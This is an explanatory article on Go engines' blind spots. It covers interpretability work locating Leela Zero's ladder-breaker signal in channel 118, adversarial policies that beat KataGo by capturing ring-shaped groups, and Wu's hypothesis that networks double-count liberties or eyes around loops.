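In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured how often their engine made ladder mistakes during training, which covered about 20 million self-play games. The engine had won all 20 of its games against top professionals, but its estimate of its own winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly during those games, and they name ladders as one of the weaknesses behind the drops. To build a test set, they collected 100 games with ladders that an earlier version had played on a public server for Go programs. They took the decisive position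 from each game and added its rotations and reflections, for 800 positions in all.

The mistake rate fell overall but fluctuated widely. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed fixed, but each time the team cut the learning rate, ladder play got worse before it recovered. Searching 6,400 positions per move instead of 1,600 usually helped, but the engine still made mistakes late in training. The mistake rate is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary play, because the test positions come from games in which a ladder was decisive.

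Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks aren't suited to ladders and memorise particular situations. They add that the engine probably has to learn each additional ladder length separately. A breakdown of the mistakes by ladder length would test this, but they don't report one. Another possible cause is that self-play supplies too few examples, because strong players can see how a ladder will end and rarely play it out.

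ELF OpenGo's ladder errors were still a standard example of the flaws of AlphaZero-style training when Shih and colleagues cited them in December 2025. Wu avoided the problem in KataGo by having ordinary code read the ladders and pass the results to the network. Leela Zero's network doesn't receive this input. According to Du, Leela Zero couldn't read ladders at all a few years before 2023, but its 40-block network can judge at least the simple ones.

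### Fifty pairs of boards

To find out how the network does this, Du generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair show the start of the same ladder, but only one has a breaker. The ladder's position, its starting length and the breaker's position vary between pairs. Black is always the attacker and moves next, as in the diagram. Without running any search, Du recorded the log probability that the policy head gives to the move that continues the ladder.

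The average log probability Du found was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The network therefore responds strongly to the breaker. These percentages are geometric means, so a few very low probabilities pull them down more than they would an ordinary average. The policy head also gives probability to good moves elsewhere, so the 39.7% isn't the network's estimate of the chance that the ladder works.

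Du used only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. A longer starting ladder leaves less of the path to read, so it should be easier for a general method. Du attributes the errors on longer ladders to their rarity in the training games, since players almost never continue a ladder that far. This suggests that the network relies on familiar shapes, but Du didn't retrain it with more long ladders to check.

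Du then used activation patching. Each patch takes activations from the board with the breaker and puts them into the network while it processes the board without one. The size of the effect is

effect = (L_patched − L_none) / (L_breaker − L_none)

where each L is the log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network now treats the board as if the breaker were there. Suppose a patch lowers the log probability from −0.925 to −2.15. The effect is (−2.15 + 0.925) / (−3.375 + 0.925) = −1.225 / −2.45, or 50%. The probability of the ladder move has then fallen from 39.7% to 11.6%, which is already most of the way to 3.4%. An effect on this scale usually looks larger when converted to percentage points.

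### Many layers contribute

Du first patched each of the 256 channels in turn, across all the blocks. Thirteen channels had an effect below 0.1%, and another 91 between 0.1% and 1%. Du concluded that a major part of the network isn't involved in judging the ladder. That is true, but the other 152 channels, or 59%, had an effect of at least 1%.

An ordinary patch changes everything that later blocks compute from the patched numbers, so it can't show which route the information takes. Path patching isolates one route. It works most naturally in a network where each block adds its output to a running total, and Leela Zero isn't quite like that because each block also replaces negative results with zero. Du therefore rewrote the block's formula. If x is a number entering a block and f is the block's correction, define

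g = max(0, x + f) − x

The number the block outputs is then exactly x + g. When x + f isn't negative, g equals f. When x is 3 and f is −10, g is −3, so the output is zero. The final activations are the initial ones plus the 40 values of g, one from each block.

Information can either go through each block's computation or skip it, so a network with three blocks has 2³ = 8 routes. An ordinary patch at the first block affects the four routes that go through its computation. A path patch can measure the block's direct effect by changing only the route that runs from that block straight to the output. The policy head receives the patched value of g, while the later blocks receive the original.

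Blocks before number 10 had essentially no direct effect on the ladder move. Most of the middle blocks contributed a little, though 17 and 24 seemed to do nothing, and the effect grew towards the end of the network. A few late blocks instead made the network less confident in the ladder move when there was no breaker. Du suggests that these blocks may keep the network from being overconfident, but didn't test this.

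Du thought a full map of the important combinations of block and channel would be too large to understand, even with enough computing power to produce it. The largest circuit researchers had mapped at the time was for a sentence-completion task in the language model GPT-2 small, which has only 156 comparable parts, while Leela Zero has 10,240.

### The bottleneck in channel 118

Du measured the total effect of the connections between every pair of blocks, including all downstream effects. The first five or so blocks mattered most, even though they have no direct effect. They seem to compute features that many later blocks use.

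Most of the information about the breaker goes through a single channel. Patching channel 118 in blocks 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for channel 244, the next most important. At these effect sizes, patching channel 118 would lower the average probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%, and patching channel 244 would lower it to about 27%. The patch to channel 118 changes 1,805 numbers (361 points in each of five blocks) out of the roughly 3.7 million that the 40 blocks pass on.

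The gap between the two channels is too large to be explained by picking the best of 256. However, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes patches in one direction only, from the board with the breaker to the board without it. These show that channel 118 is nearly sufficient to make the network react to a breaker that isn't there. They don't show that the channel is necessary for reacting to a real one, because other channels might carry a copy of the information. The reverse patch would test this by putting channel 118's activations from the board without the breaker into the run on the board with it. If that brought the ladder move back to nearly 40%, there would be no important copy elsewhere.

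On Du's example board, information from the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move. Channel 118's activations on the two boards are already very different by the fifth block (block 4), so the channel responds to the breaker almost as early as it can. This leaves little room for an earlier stage that the patching might have missed.

By the same arithmetic, information can move at most 11 points through the initial convolution and five blocks, so a breaker 15 lines from the start of a ladder can't yet have affected any activation there. Channel 118 could mark such a breaker partway along the diagonal, and later blocks could bring the signal closer. The 79.9% is an average over all 50 pairs. A separate average for each distance would show whether the bottleneck also exists for distant breakers.

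Du next used repeated path patching to study how the earlier blocks produce the signal in channel 118. This identified 154 important combinations of block and channel, with 41 in block 0, 58 in block 1, 37 in block 2 and 18 in block 3, involving 89 different channels. These 154 make up 15% of the combinations in those four blocks and recovered an effect of 31.5%, or about 40% of what channel 118 transmits. Most of the effect comes from outside them. So although the information passes through one channel, the network computes it across a large part of the early blocks.

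### A signal for breakers, not for ladders

Channel 118 carries information about a stone that would break a ladder, even when there is no ladder on the board. To check whether the channel also recognises ladders, Du moved one of Black's stones so that the ladder disappeared. The policy changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost the same. Some other part of the network must therefore detect whether a ladder is present, and the later blocks would then combine the two signals. Du didn't look for the ladder detector, because both boards in every pair contain a ladder and patching between them can't reveal it.

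Even "breaker" may be too specific a name. The two boards in a pair differ in whether the extra white stone is there, so a channel that responded to any white stone to the lower left of the ladder, on the path or not, could have produced the same 79.9%. Du reports no comparison between a white stone at b in the diagram, which breaks the ladder, and one at c, which doesn't. If channel 118 responded equally to both, the later blocks would have to compute whether the stone is in the way. Other useful tests would be a black stone at b and a white stone that helps White from beside the path.

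All of this applies to ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Ladders can run in four diagonal directions, and the network has a separate mechanism for each. An invented rule shows why a convolutional network might need four mechanisms. Suppose a channel marks every white stone with a 1, and each convolution also copies the mark to a point from its lower left neighbour. A stone at C4 then marks D5, E6, F7 and so on up the diagonal. The network could use these marks to detect that a ladder coming from the upper right is heading towards C4. For a ladder coming from the upper left, the convolution would have to copy from the lower right neighbour instead, which takes different weights. Convolutions don't automatically carry weights over from one direction to another, so training has to produce each set.

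The invented rule, like the real channel 118, doesn't depend on whether there is a ladder on the board. The real computation must be more complicated, because Du needed 154 combinations to recover less than half of it.

Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked with Du, looked at the other three directions. Each appears to have its own breaker channel, which forms about as early and also has a large effect. The post gives no figures for these channels, but this is the closest thing to a replication of Du's result, and it suggests that the network generally uses an early breaker signal to handle ladders in any direction. It also helps explain why the network plays equally well in all four, since rotated and reflected training positions give each direction the same number of examples.

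### Does the network play the ladder out?

Du had hoped to learn whether Leela Zero searches by working through a sequence of moves inside the network. When Du plotted the activations, some channels appeared to play out the ladder, but patching showed that they had no causal role in the network's judgement. The plots alone were misleading, which is a good reason to be careful with the territory and ko channels that Wu identified by eye.

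Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than an internal search, because the judgement forms by block 4. A breaker about eight lines away diagonally is roughly 30 moves into the chase, but the network has applied only 11 convolutions by the end of block 4, so it can't have simulated those moves at one per convolution. It could still process several moves at once, and a rule that follows the diagonal is a kind of shortcut for lookahead. The finding therefore rules out move-by-move simulation more clearly than it rules out other methods that use the ladder's future path.

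It also doesn't settle the question for other positions or other games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports causal evidence that Leela Chess Zero's network uses future moves to choose its current one, at least in tactically complex positions. The researchers followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Like Du, they couldn't say exactly what algorithm it had learned. A ladder may be a poor place to look for lookahead because every move is forced and the result follows from the position of a stone, a shortcut that many life-and-death problems lack.

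### A located cause without an algorithm

Du's experiment gives the best causal evidence so far about how a Go network evaluates a specific tactic. It shows that information about the breaker passes through channel 118 and that changing a few numbers there changes the policy. But nobody can yet predict from the weights before the channel which stones will activate it, or explain from the weights after it how the network lowers the probability of the ladder move.

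Taufeeque and colleagues explained their Sokoban network in much more detail. They found convolution weights that extend a planned path, weights that make it turn, and signals that stop it when it reaches a target or an obstacle. When two paths compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another until one wins. A similar account of ladders would identify the weights that carry the breaker's signal along the diagonal, what stops the signal at a black stone, and where it is combined with the information that a ladder is present. With such an account, a researcher could predict which unusual ladders Leela Zero will misread before testing them, which isn't possible from channel 118 alone.

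As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the channel 118 result on another Go network. Sandmann and colleagues mention Du's work only for the logit lens. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict ladder outcomes and got better accuracy from a network with attention layers, but they didn't look for the channels responsible. So it is unknown whether other networks also have an early bottleneck.

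ELF OpenGo would be a good network to test. It has 20 blocks of 256 channels and learned from self-play without ladder inputs. Facebook AI Research released 1,500 versions of it from different points in training, and the team's 100 ladder positions are also public. Du suggested looking for the moment when Leela Zero learned to read ladders, and these files would allow the same study of ELF OpenGo. A breaker channel that appeared just as ladder mistakes became rarer, and weakened whenever a cut in the learning rate made ladder play worse, would connect the mechanism to the errors that Tian and colleagues measured. If the mistakes became rarer without such a channel, Leela Zero's bottleneck would be only one of several ways to learn ladders.

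## How engines misjudge cyclic groups

Engines make fewer ladder mistakes as they train, and KataGo avoids most of them because ordinary code reads ladders for it. But KataGo still misjudged cyclic groups after years of training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that captures such groups and wins 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although the program loses to beginners.

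This invented position shows the shape.

```
    A B C D E F G H J
 9  . . . . . O . . .
 8  . O O O O . O O .
 7  . O X X X X X O .
 6  . O X . O O X O .
 5  . O X O . O X O .
 4  . O X O O O X O .
 3  . O X X X X X O .
 2  . O O O O O O O .
 1  . . . . . . . . .
```

Black's 16 stones form a ring around a white group, and White has surrounded the ring from outside. The ring has two liberties, F8 and D6. The inner white group also has two, D6 and E5, but Black can't capture it by playing E5 while D6 is open. White can therefore capture the ring no matter who moves next. If Black plays D6 to attack the inner group, White plays F8 and captures first. If Black plays anywhere else, White fills the ring's remaining liberties.

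Rings in real games are usually larger, and they may still have many liberties when the decisive mistake happens. The program built rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

The program is an adversary trained only to beat KataGo. It learns much as KataGo does, but by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trains only on data from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's network on whatever positions they needed but didn't use its weights directly, so anyone with a running copy of an engine could attack it in the same way.

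An ordinary search uses one policy head to suggest moves for both players. The adversary's search uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's policy head for KataGo's replies, so it can find moves that would fail against a sensible opponent but work against KataGo. These predicted replies don't account for KataGo's search. The adversary could run KataGo's full search for every reply, but against an opponent with 4,096 visits, each of its moves would then take about 4,096 times as much computation.

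The adversary started from random weights, so it would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early 6-block KataGo network and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. After reaching a 40-block network, the strongest with a reliable rating in 2022, they raised KataGo's search in steps from none to 131,072 visits. The adversary has a 6-block network and searches 600 positions per move. Its training took about 1 million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo's network.

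An earlier adversary had won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting Tromp-Taylor scoring. It left a few doomed stones in KataGo's territory and passed. When KataGo passed too, the game ended and that territory counted for neither player. This pass attack doesn't depend on how KataGo reads groups, and it never worked against a version that Wang and colleagues had patched not to pass too early, so they trained the cyclic adversary against that version.

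The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a very weak player. Its wins therefore point to a specific weakness in KataGo, which a high win rate alone wouldn't show, since a stronger player would also beat KataGo. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level.

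The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search used KataGo's policy head to predict the novices' moves. But even against KataGo, its win rate didn't improve when it searched more than 600 positions. It seems to rely more on a learned routine than on lookahead.

### The capture, move by move

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White's opening was poor, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10.

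At move 20, White began a sequence that left it with a small enclosed group in one quarter of the board. The group's eye space was a two-by-two square, which is too compact to split into two eyes against correct play, so by normal standards it was dead. White played most of its other moves on the second and third lines from the edge, which gave Black the whole centre. The researchers suspect that this helped White later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

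From move 74, White built a trap around its dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded the black stones in the upper left, while those stones formed a ring around the dead white group. White's moves were slow, and Black had many chances to connect the ring to safety or break out.

Just before move 189, Black had a last chance to save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The expert judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after White played move 189, the ring could no longer be saved. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no way to make up the loss.

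The result of such a game depends almost entirely on this one capture. The project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has little territory if the trap fails.

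KataGo may not have recognised the danger even in the games it won. The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and in all ten KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but played elsewhere, sometimes because it wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. Most of these moves would also have made sense for a player simply finishing off a game with a large lead.

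### Why more search only partly helps

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it still loses most games at visit counts far beyond normal use.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | original | 72% | 50 |

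Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any person with about 128 visits or more. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so either could easily be off by ten percentage points, and the difference between them may be due to chance.

A search can correct a bad evaluation only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Suppose the network gives Black a 99% chance of winning in every position until White is about to capture the ring. A move that saves the ring then appears no more likely to win than a move that gains two points elsewhere, and KataGo's preference for a higher score favours the two points. The search has to follow the game to the capture to distinguish the two moves correctly.

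The policy head can make this very slow. KataGo's search uses its own policy head to predict White's moves, and a network that rates the ring as safe may give little probability to moves that attack it. Suppose the right attacking move gets 1% and the alternatives look equally good. By the PUCT formula from earlier, with the full penalty of 0.2 for an untried move, the search first tries the move after about 330 visits to that position. After that, the move gets about 1% of the visits. If the capture requires two such moves in a row, the search needs about 33,000 visits to reach the second, and about 3.3 million to reach a third.

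Finding the capture also has little effect at first, because the search averages the evaluations of all the positions beyond a move. If 100 of 10,000 positions give Black a 1% chance of winning and the rest give 99%, the average is still 98%. The search then sends more visits to the line that favours White, but it takes many of them to bring the average down.

The win rates in the table don't prove that more search helps KataGo recognize the danger. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves by assuming no search, so its predictions may become less accurate as KataGo searches more, or KataGo may happen to form fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested single positions from ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. The expert picked the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits and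 in eight with 500,000. So more search does improve its play once a ring is in danger.

Those ten games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version sets traps that take more moves to play out. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the adversary captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 wins against KataGo with less search, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014).

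The adversary's development during training also suggests that depth matters. At one stage, it beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, and most of these groups weren't rings. The capture usually came immediately after the mistake, and this version won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary then turned to rings, and it began to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits once its traps left more moves between the mistake and the capture.

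Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and gave it a billion visits to search each one. It still chose a losing move in all five. An unlimited search would eventually find the right moves, but no practical amount of computing can make up for evaluations this bad.

### Near certainty until the capture

KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game that it goes on to lose. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then it's usually too late, as the figures of 6.4 and 8.4 moves show.

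Wang and colleagues measured the error over whole games with the same kind of loss that trains the value head. A 99% prediction of a win has a loss of 0.01 if the player wins and 4.6 if the player loses, while a 50% prediction always has a loss of 0.69. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average loss was well above the level of ordinary self-play for most of the game. It came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end, which is almost nine tenths of the way through a 370-move game.

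These estimates come from KataGo with 4,096 visits, so search doesn't quickly correct the error. The late collapse may be related to KataGo's liberty planes, which stay blank for a ring until it is down to three liberties. Checking how many liberties the ring has when the collapse happens would test this.

In some games, the network's estimate swings back and forth before it settles on a loss. Wang and colleagues show a randomly chosen game in which the estimate changes abruptly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. Captures in a ko repeatedly remove and replace stones, so small changes in the position may switch the network between two very different judgements. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

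### The same misjudgement in other engines

The adversary also won some games against engines it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. A beginner would normally have no chance against either engine.

The adversary's low win rates against these engines don't show that the engines judge rings better than KataGo does. The adversary's search still used KataGo's policy head, so it often predicted the wrong replies. It had also learned to build rings against the moves KataGo tends to play. An engine that tends to play different moves might disrupt the plan by accident, without ever rating the ring as in danger.

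People can adapt their plan to the opponent, so their games are a better test. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on KGS, which ran a version of KataGo. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, enough to make a professional practically certain to beat any opponent.

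Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. In the game against Leela Zero, he had the inner group in place by move 61. At move 95, he passed up a safe connection to surround Leela Zero's ring, and he finished surrounding it by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it didn't, and it resigned after losing the ring at move 199.

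Other players have used the attack against the engines ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds Golaxy to the list and shows that new versions of the attack still beat KataGo's strongest network from May 2024, which had already trained on some cyclic positions.

An engine's evaluations of fixed positions can show exactly what it misjudged, which wins alone can't. Wu set up test positions by hand and looked at the policy and value outputs of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero. All three badly misjudged cyclic groups, as KataGo did. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dates these tests to about 2020 or 2021 and is less sure that MiniGo was among the engines. He therefore knew about the weakness before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary, and they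 learned of it only afterwards.

Wu doesn't report how many positions he tested or any error rates, so his tests can't show how often each network fails. But together with the human wins, the tests are good evidence that the weakness isn't an accident of one training run. They don't identify the cause, because all these networks use convolutions and learned from self-play.

Wu also tested which feature of a position triggers the error, by making small edits and watching KataGo's ownership map. In the invented position above, for example, changing the stone at G3 to white would leave Black's other 15 stones as one group with the same two liberties. The inner white group would still have no way out, because G3 touches it only diagonally, and White could still capture the black stones. But the black group would no longer be a loop. Wu reports that KataGo consistently misjudges positions with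 the loop and that the error disappears when an edit like this breaks it, whether most of the ring's liberties are inside or outside. He takes this as support for his theory that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once.

KataGo can misjudge a group even before the ring is complete. In the game that the expert analysed, the ring still lacked one stone when KataGo missed its last chance to save the group. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats such a near-ring as a ring. Black could still fill the gap, whereas a white stone at G3 would block it permanently, so the network may be responding to whether the stones can still join up.

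## The hypothesis that liberties and eyes are counted more than once

Wu's explanation for the error is that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. On a ring, the totals come back to where they started, and the network adds the same liberties again. In Wang and colleagues' version, the network cannot detect when a total has returned to a point it already covers, so it rates the ring as very safe whatever its real situation. Nobody appears to have found these totals inside a network. The argument for them is based on how convolutions work and how engines judge edited positions.

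### Running totals

A 3×3 convolution moves information by only one point, so information about the far end of a long group needs dozens of layers to arrive. The layers share no weights, so training adjusts each one separately and keeps whatever lowers the loss. Wu thinks a natural result is a set of channels, each holding the number of liberties found so far in one direction.

In his example, a stone in a horizontal row has one liberty directly above it. It receives a total of 3 from its eastern neighbour and 1 from its western neighbour. It adds its own liberty to each, then passes 4 west and 2 east. The directions have to stay separate because, with a single total, two neighbouring stones would keep adding each other's numbers, and the count for even a two-stone group would grow at every layer.

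This method counts correctly on a group shaped like a tree, where only one path along the stones connects any two of them. Groups in real games rarely have that shape. Here is Black's group from the five-by-five board again.

```
    A B C
 5  X X O
 4  X X O
 3  . X O
 2  . X O
 1  . X O
```

The empty point A3 touches two black stones, so adding up liberties stone by stone gives four instead of three. The four stones at the top also form a small loop. A network that counts this way must therefore correct for some double counting. Wu doesn't expect small loops to cause trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops are common in training games. The network also has to recognise the small ring of stones around a one-point eye for other reasons. Wu's explanation applies only to loops too large for these local corrections.

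### Three laps of a ring

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose 24 stones form the outline of a seven-by-seven square. Number them from 1 to 24 around the ring, and give stones 1, 7, 13 and 19 one liberty each. Let ℓᵢ be the liberties of stone i itself and Rᵢ(t) the total that has reached it from the lower-numbered side after t convolutions. Then

Rᵢ(t + 1) = Rᵢ₋₁(t) + ℓᵢ₋₁

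with every total starting at zero. A second channel does the same in the other direction. The network's count at a stone is the stone's own liberties plus the two totals that reach it.

If the stones form an open chain, nothing comes before stone 1, so R₁ stays at zero. R₂ reaches its final value after one convolution, R₃ after two, and so on to the end of the chain. On the ring, stone 24 comes before stone 1, so the totals never settle. The table gives the count at stone 13.

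| Convolutions | Open chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 24 | 4 | 9 |
| 48 | 4 | 17 |
| 80 | 4 | 27 |

The blocks of a 40-block KataGo network contain 80 convolutions, enough for information to travel around a ring of 24 stones more than three times in each direction. After t convolutions, the count on a ring of n stones includes each liberty (1 + 2t)/n times on average, which is 6.7 times for this ring.

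The overcount begins after half a lap, when the liberty of stone 1 reaches stone 13 from both sides. A network could avoid it by stopping the addition just before half a lap, but the right place to stop depends on the size of the ring. Stopping early would also make it miscount long open chains, because in an open chain the liberty of stone 1 needs 23 convolutions to reach stone 24.

The illustration assumes that totals pass from stone to stone without loss. If each step kept 98% of a total, a liberty would still have 62% of its weight after a full lap. If each step kept 90%, it would have 8%, and further laps would add almost nothing. So the explanation works only if the signal fades slowly along the stones.

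There is some evidence that information travels this way. In the thread by RobertJasiek, Wu describes older experiments with networks too shallow to carry information across the board. An eye changed the predicted ownership of nearby stones in its group, but beyond some distance the network no longer predicted that stones of the same group were definitely alive. This suggests that the network had too few layers for information about the eye to reach the more distant stones. The experiments show how far information travels along a chain, but they don't show it travelling around a ring.

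A similar problem occurs in belief propagation, an algorithm that combines evidence about many linked variables by passing summaries between neighbours. On a tree, each piece of evidence reaches each variable once and the result is exact. On a graph with loops, evidence can return to its source and be counted again, which often makes the result overconfident. People still use the algorithm on such graphs because it needs little computation and is often accurate enough. Wu's explanation involves the same trade-off, since large rings are so rare in ordinary games that a method that fails on them has little effect on the network's overall performance.

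### Breaking the ring without freeing the inner group

Wu's main evidence comes from the edits described earlier, which removed KataGo's error by breaking the ring. Wu kept the inner group fully surrounded, so the edits did not change the correct answer by letting that group escape.

He also tried edits that didn't change the topology, such as filling an eye, adding or removing a liberty, or changing whether a neighbouring group was alive when this didn't affect the fight. According to his posts in RobertJasiek's thread, the large error appeared when he added the connection that closed the ring, but not when he made these other edits. He read the results from the ownership map, so a shift elsewhere on the board is unlikely to have misled him.

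A writer on the forum LessWrong objected that miscounting around a ring couldn't fully explain the misjudgments, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because if KataGo handles inside liberties well until the group closes into a ring, the problem is the ring rather than the inside liberties.

That reply is convincing about what triggers the error, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. A network could make the same mistakes without counting anything. Large rings in ordinary games are often alive for other reasons, so training could teach the network a crude rule that any group forming a ring is safe. This rule would also stop applying once the ring was broken, and KataGo's judgement would recover just as Wu observed.

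Asked whether all this was guesswork, Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" He had inspected some activations directly, and a colleague had done a little unpublished work on them, but much of the account came from watching outputs. In early 2023 he was more than 70% confident that convolutions together with a shortage of examples are the main reason for the error, even if the details about passing totals are wrong. Confidence in the specific mechanism should be lower. Part of the broader claim is also now in doubt, since *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an engine without a convolutional trunk that has the same weakness.

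The error also appears when the ring still lacks a stone, as in the game where KataGo missed its last chance to save the group. Totals passed only between touching stones couldn't cross that gap, so the explanation works only if totals also pass across an empty point that the owner could fill. This is plausible, because strong players treat such stones as connected, and a useful estimate of a group's strength has to include that connection. If this is right, the error should shrink as the missing connection becomes easier to cut, and disappear once an enemy stone blocks it.

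### Networks that miss a large group in atari

Go networks had trouble counting liberties before anyone used cyclic groups to attack them. Issue 877 on Leela Zero's GitHub page collects positions in which the engine doesn't recognise that a large group is in atari, or that a move would put it in atari. Wang and colleagues say the known cases involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations, where an intermediate player would easily see the capture.

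Wu found that networks count well on small groups but poorly on large, spiky ones. When he supplied liberty counts as input, these failures disappeared, as far as he could tell. The same inputs helped little with ladders, where the groups are small and the difficulty is the distance to a relevant stone.

The failures in Leela Zero are good evidence that training doesn't produce an exact counting method. Wu thinks the network learns layers of rules of thumb that nearly always work, and that the positions where they fail are too rare for training to fix them. But these failures are not direct evidence that the network overcounts by passing totals around a ring, because a spiky group needn't contain one. On a group without loops, passing totals should give the right answer if the network has enough layers. Either Leela Zero passes its totals inaccurately or it uses some other method, so its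 method is messier than the one in the illustration.

Wu expects the network to track "fighting liberties", the number of moves a capture would realistically take, rather than literal liberties. This number can differ from fight to fight. A group might have four fighting liberties against one enemy group and six against another, because two of the liberties or preparatory moves help in only one of the fights. When a capture depends on a ko, no whole number describes the situation properly.

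This makes the liberty version hard to test. If a probe found no inflated count of literal liberties on a ring, the network could still be inflating some fuzzier measure of strength. A large overcount also wouldn't always have the same effect. A surrounded group with many liberties and no eyes is dead if all its neighbours have two eyes, since the neighbours can't be captured and the opponent can fill the group's liberties at leisure. Training also does little to determine how a network responds to a count far above the normal range, so different networks might respond differently.

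### One eye counted twice

Wu therefore recommends looking at eyes. A group with two or more eyes lives whatever surrounds it, and the training data is almost perfectly consistent about this. If the network counts one eye twice, it should confidently predict that the group lives, in almost any position. Wu says that all his experiments with the networks' outputs suggest that the networks misjudge eyes in the same way as liberties.

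His earliest description included both liberties and eyes. In a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, he compares the method to walking along the group in every direction and counting eyes or liberties until each path ends, though on a ring the walk never ends. The network then rates the group as alive if it counts at least two eyes, many liberties, or more of either than the neighbouring groups have.

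The eye version of the hypothesis fits the shape of the attack. The ring surrounds a small group that looks dead by normal standards, so the network may treat the whole inside of the ring as one eye for Black. One eye isn't enough to live, but if information about it reaches a stone on the far side of the ring from both directions, and the network adds the two signals, it would count two eyes. The information would only have to travel halfway around the ring, and the network would only have to count the eye one extra time.

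Double counting may also explain why the error lasts so long. A group with two one-point eyes and no other liberties is permanently safe with only two liberties, so a low liberty count doesn't by itself mean danger. Atari does, because a group with two eyes has at least one liberty in each. A network that wrongly counted two eyes for a ring could keep evaluating the ring as safe while its liberties fell from ten to two, since only a count of one would be incompatible with two eyes. KataGo's estimate often collapses one move before the capture, when the ring should be in atari. This is an inference from the timing, since Wang and colleagues don't report the ring's liberties at that moment.

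Counting twice can only make a ring look safer than it is. A post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One*, a thread on the forum of the Go server OGS, argues that KataGo's errors on rings go in both directions and that it sometimes takes a win for a loss. In the game under discussion, KataGo could simply have killed the adversary's large ring, but started a complicated ko or played elsewhere. KataGo underrated its own position in this game, but it did so by overrating the ring's safety, which is consistent with counting twice. To contradict Wu's account, someone would need to find living rings that KataGo rates as dead.

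The best shape for testing this hypothesis is the two-headed dragon. An eye is normally false if the opponent can capture some of the stones around it and so force the owner to fill it in. If the group forms a ring, those stones may connect the long way round, so the opponent can't capture them separately and the eye is real. A group can live with two such eyes. Wu lists two-headed dragons among the positions that engines often misjudge, but doesn't say in which direction they err. If the networks rate these groups as dead, they are missing eyes, so counting the same eye more than once can't be the cause.

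### Why KataGo's inputs don't prevent the error

KataGo still misjudges cyclic groups even though Wu gave it input planes that mark groups with one, two or three liberties. The same inputs removed the failures to recognize when large groups were in atari, so the cyclic-group error can't simply be another case of that problem.

The liberty version can still be right only if the error starts while the ring has four or more liberties, when the input planes that give its liberty count are blank. In that case, the network's judgment should improve suddenly when the ring drops from four liberties to three. The group may be beyond saving by then, so KataGo could still lose most of the games. If the error continues at three and two liberties, the network must be overriding the correct count in its input.

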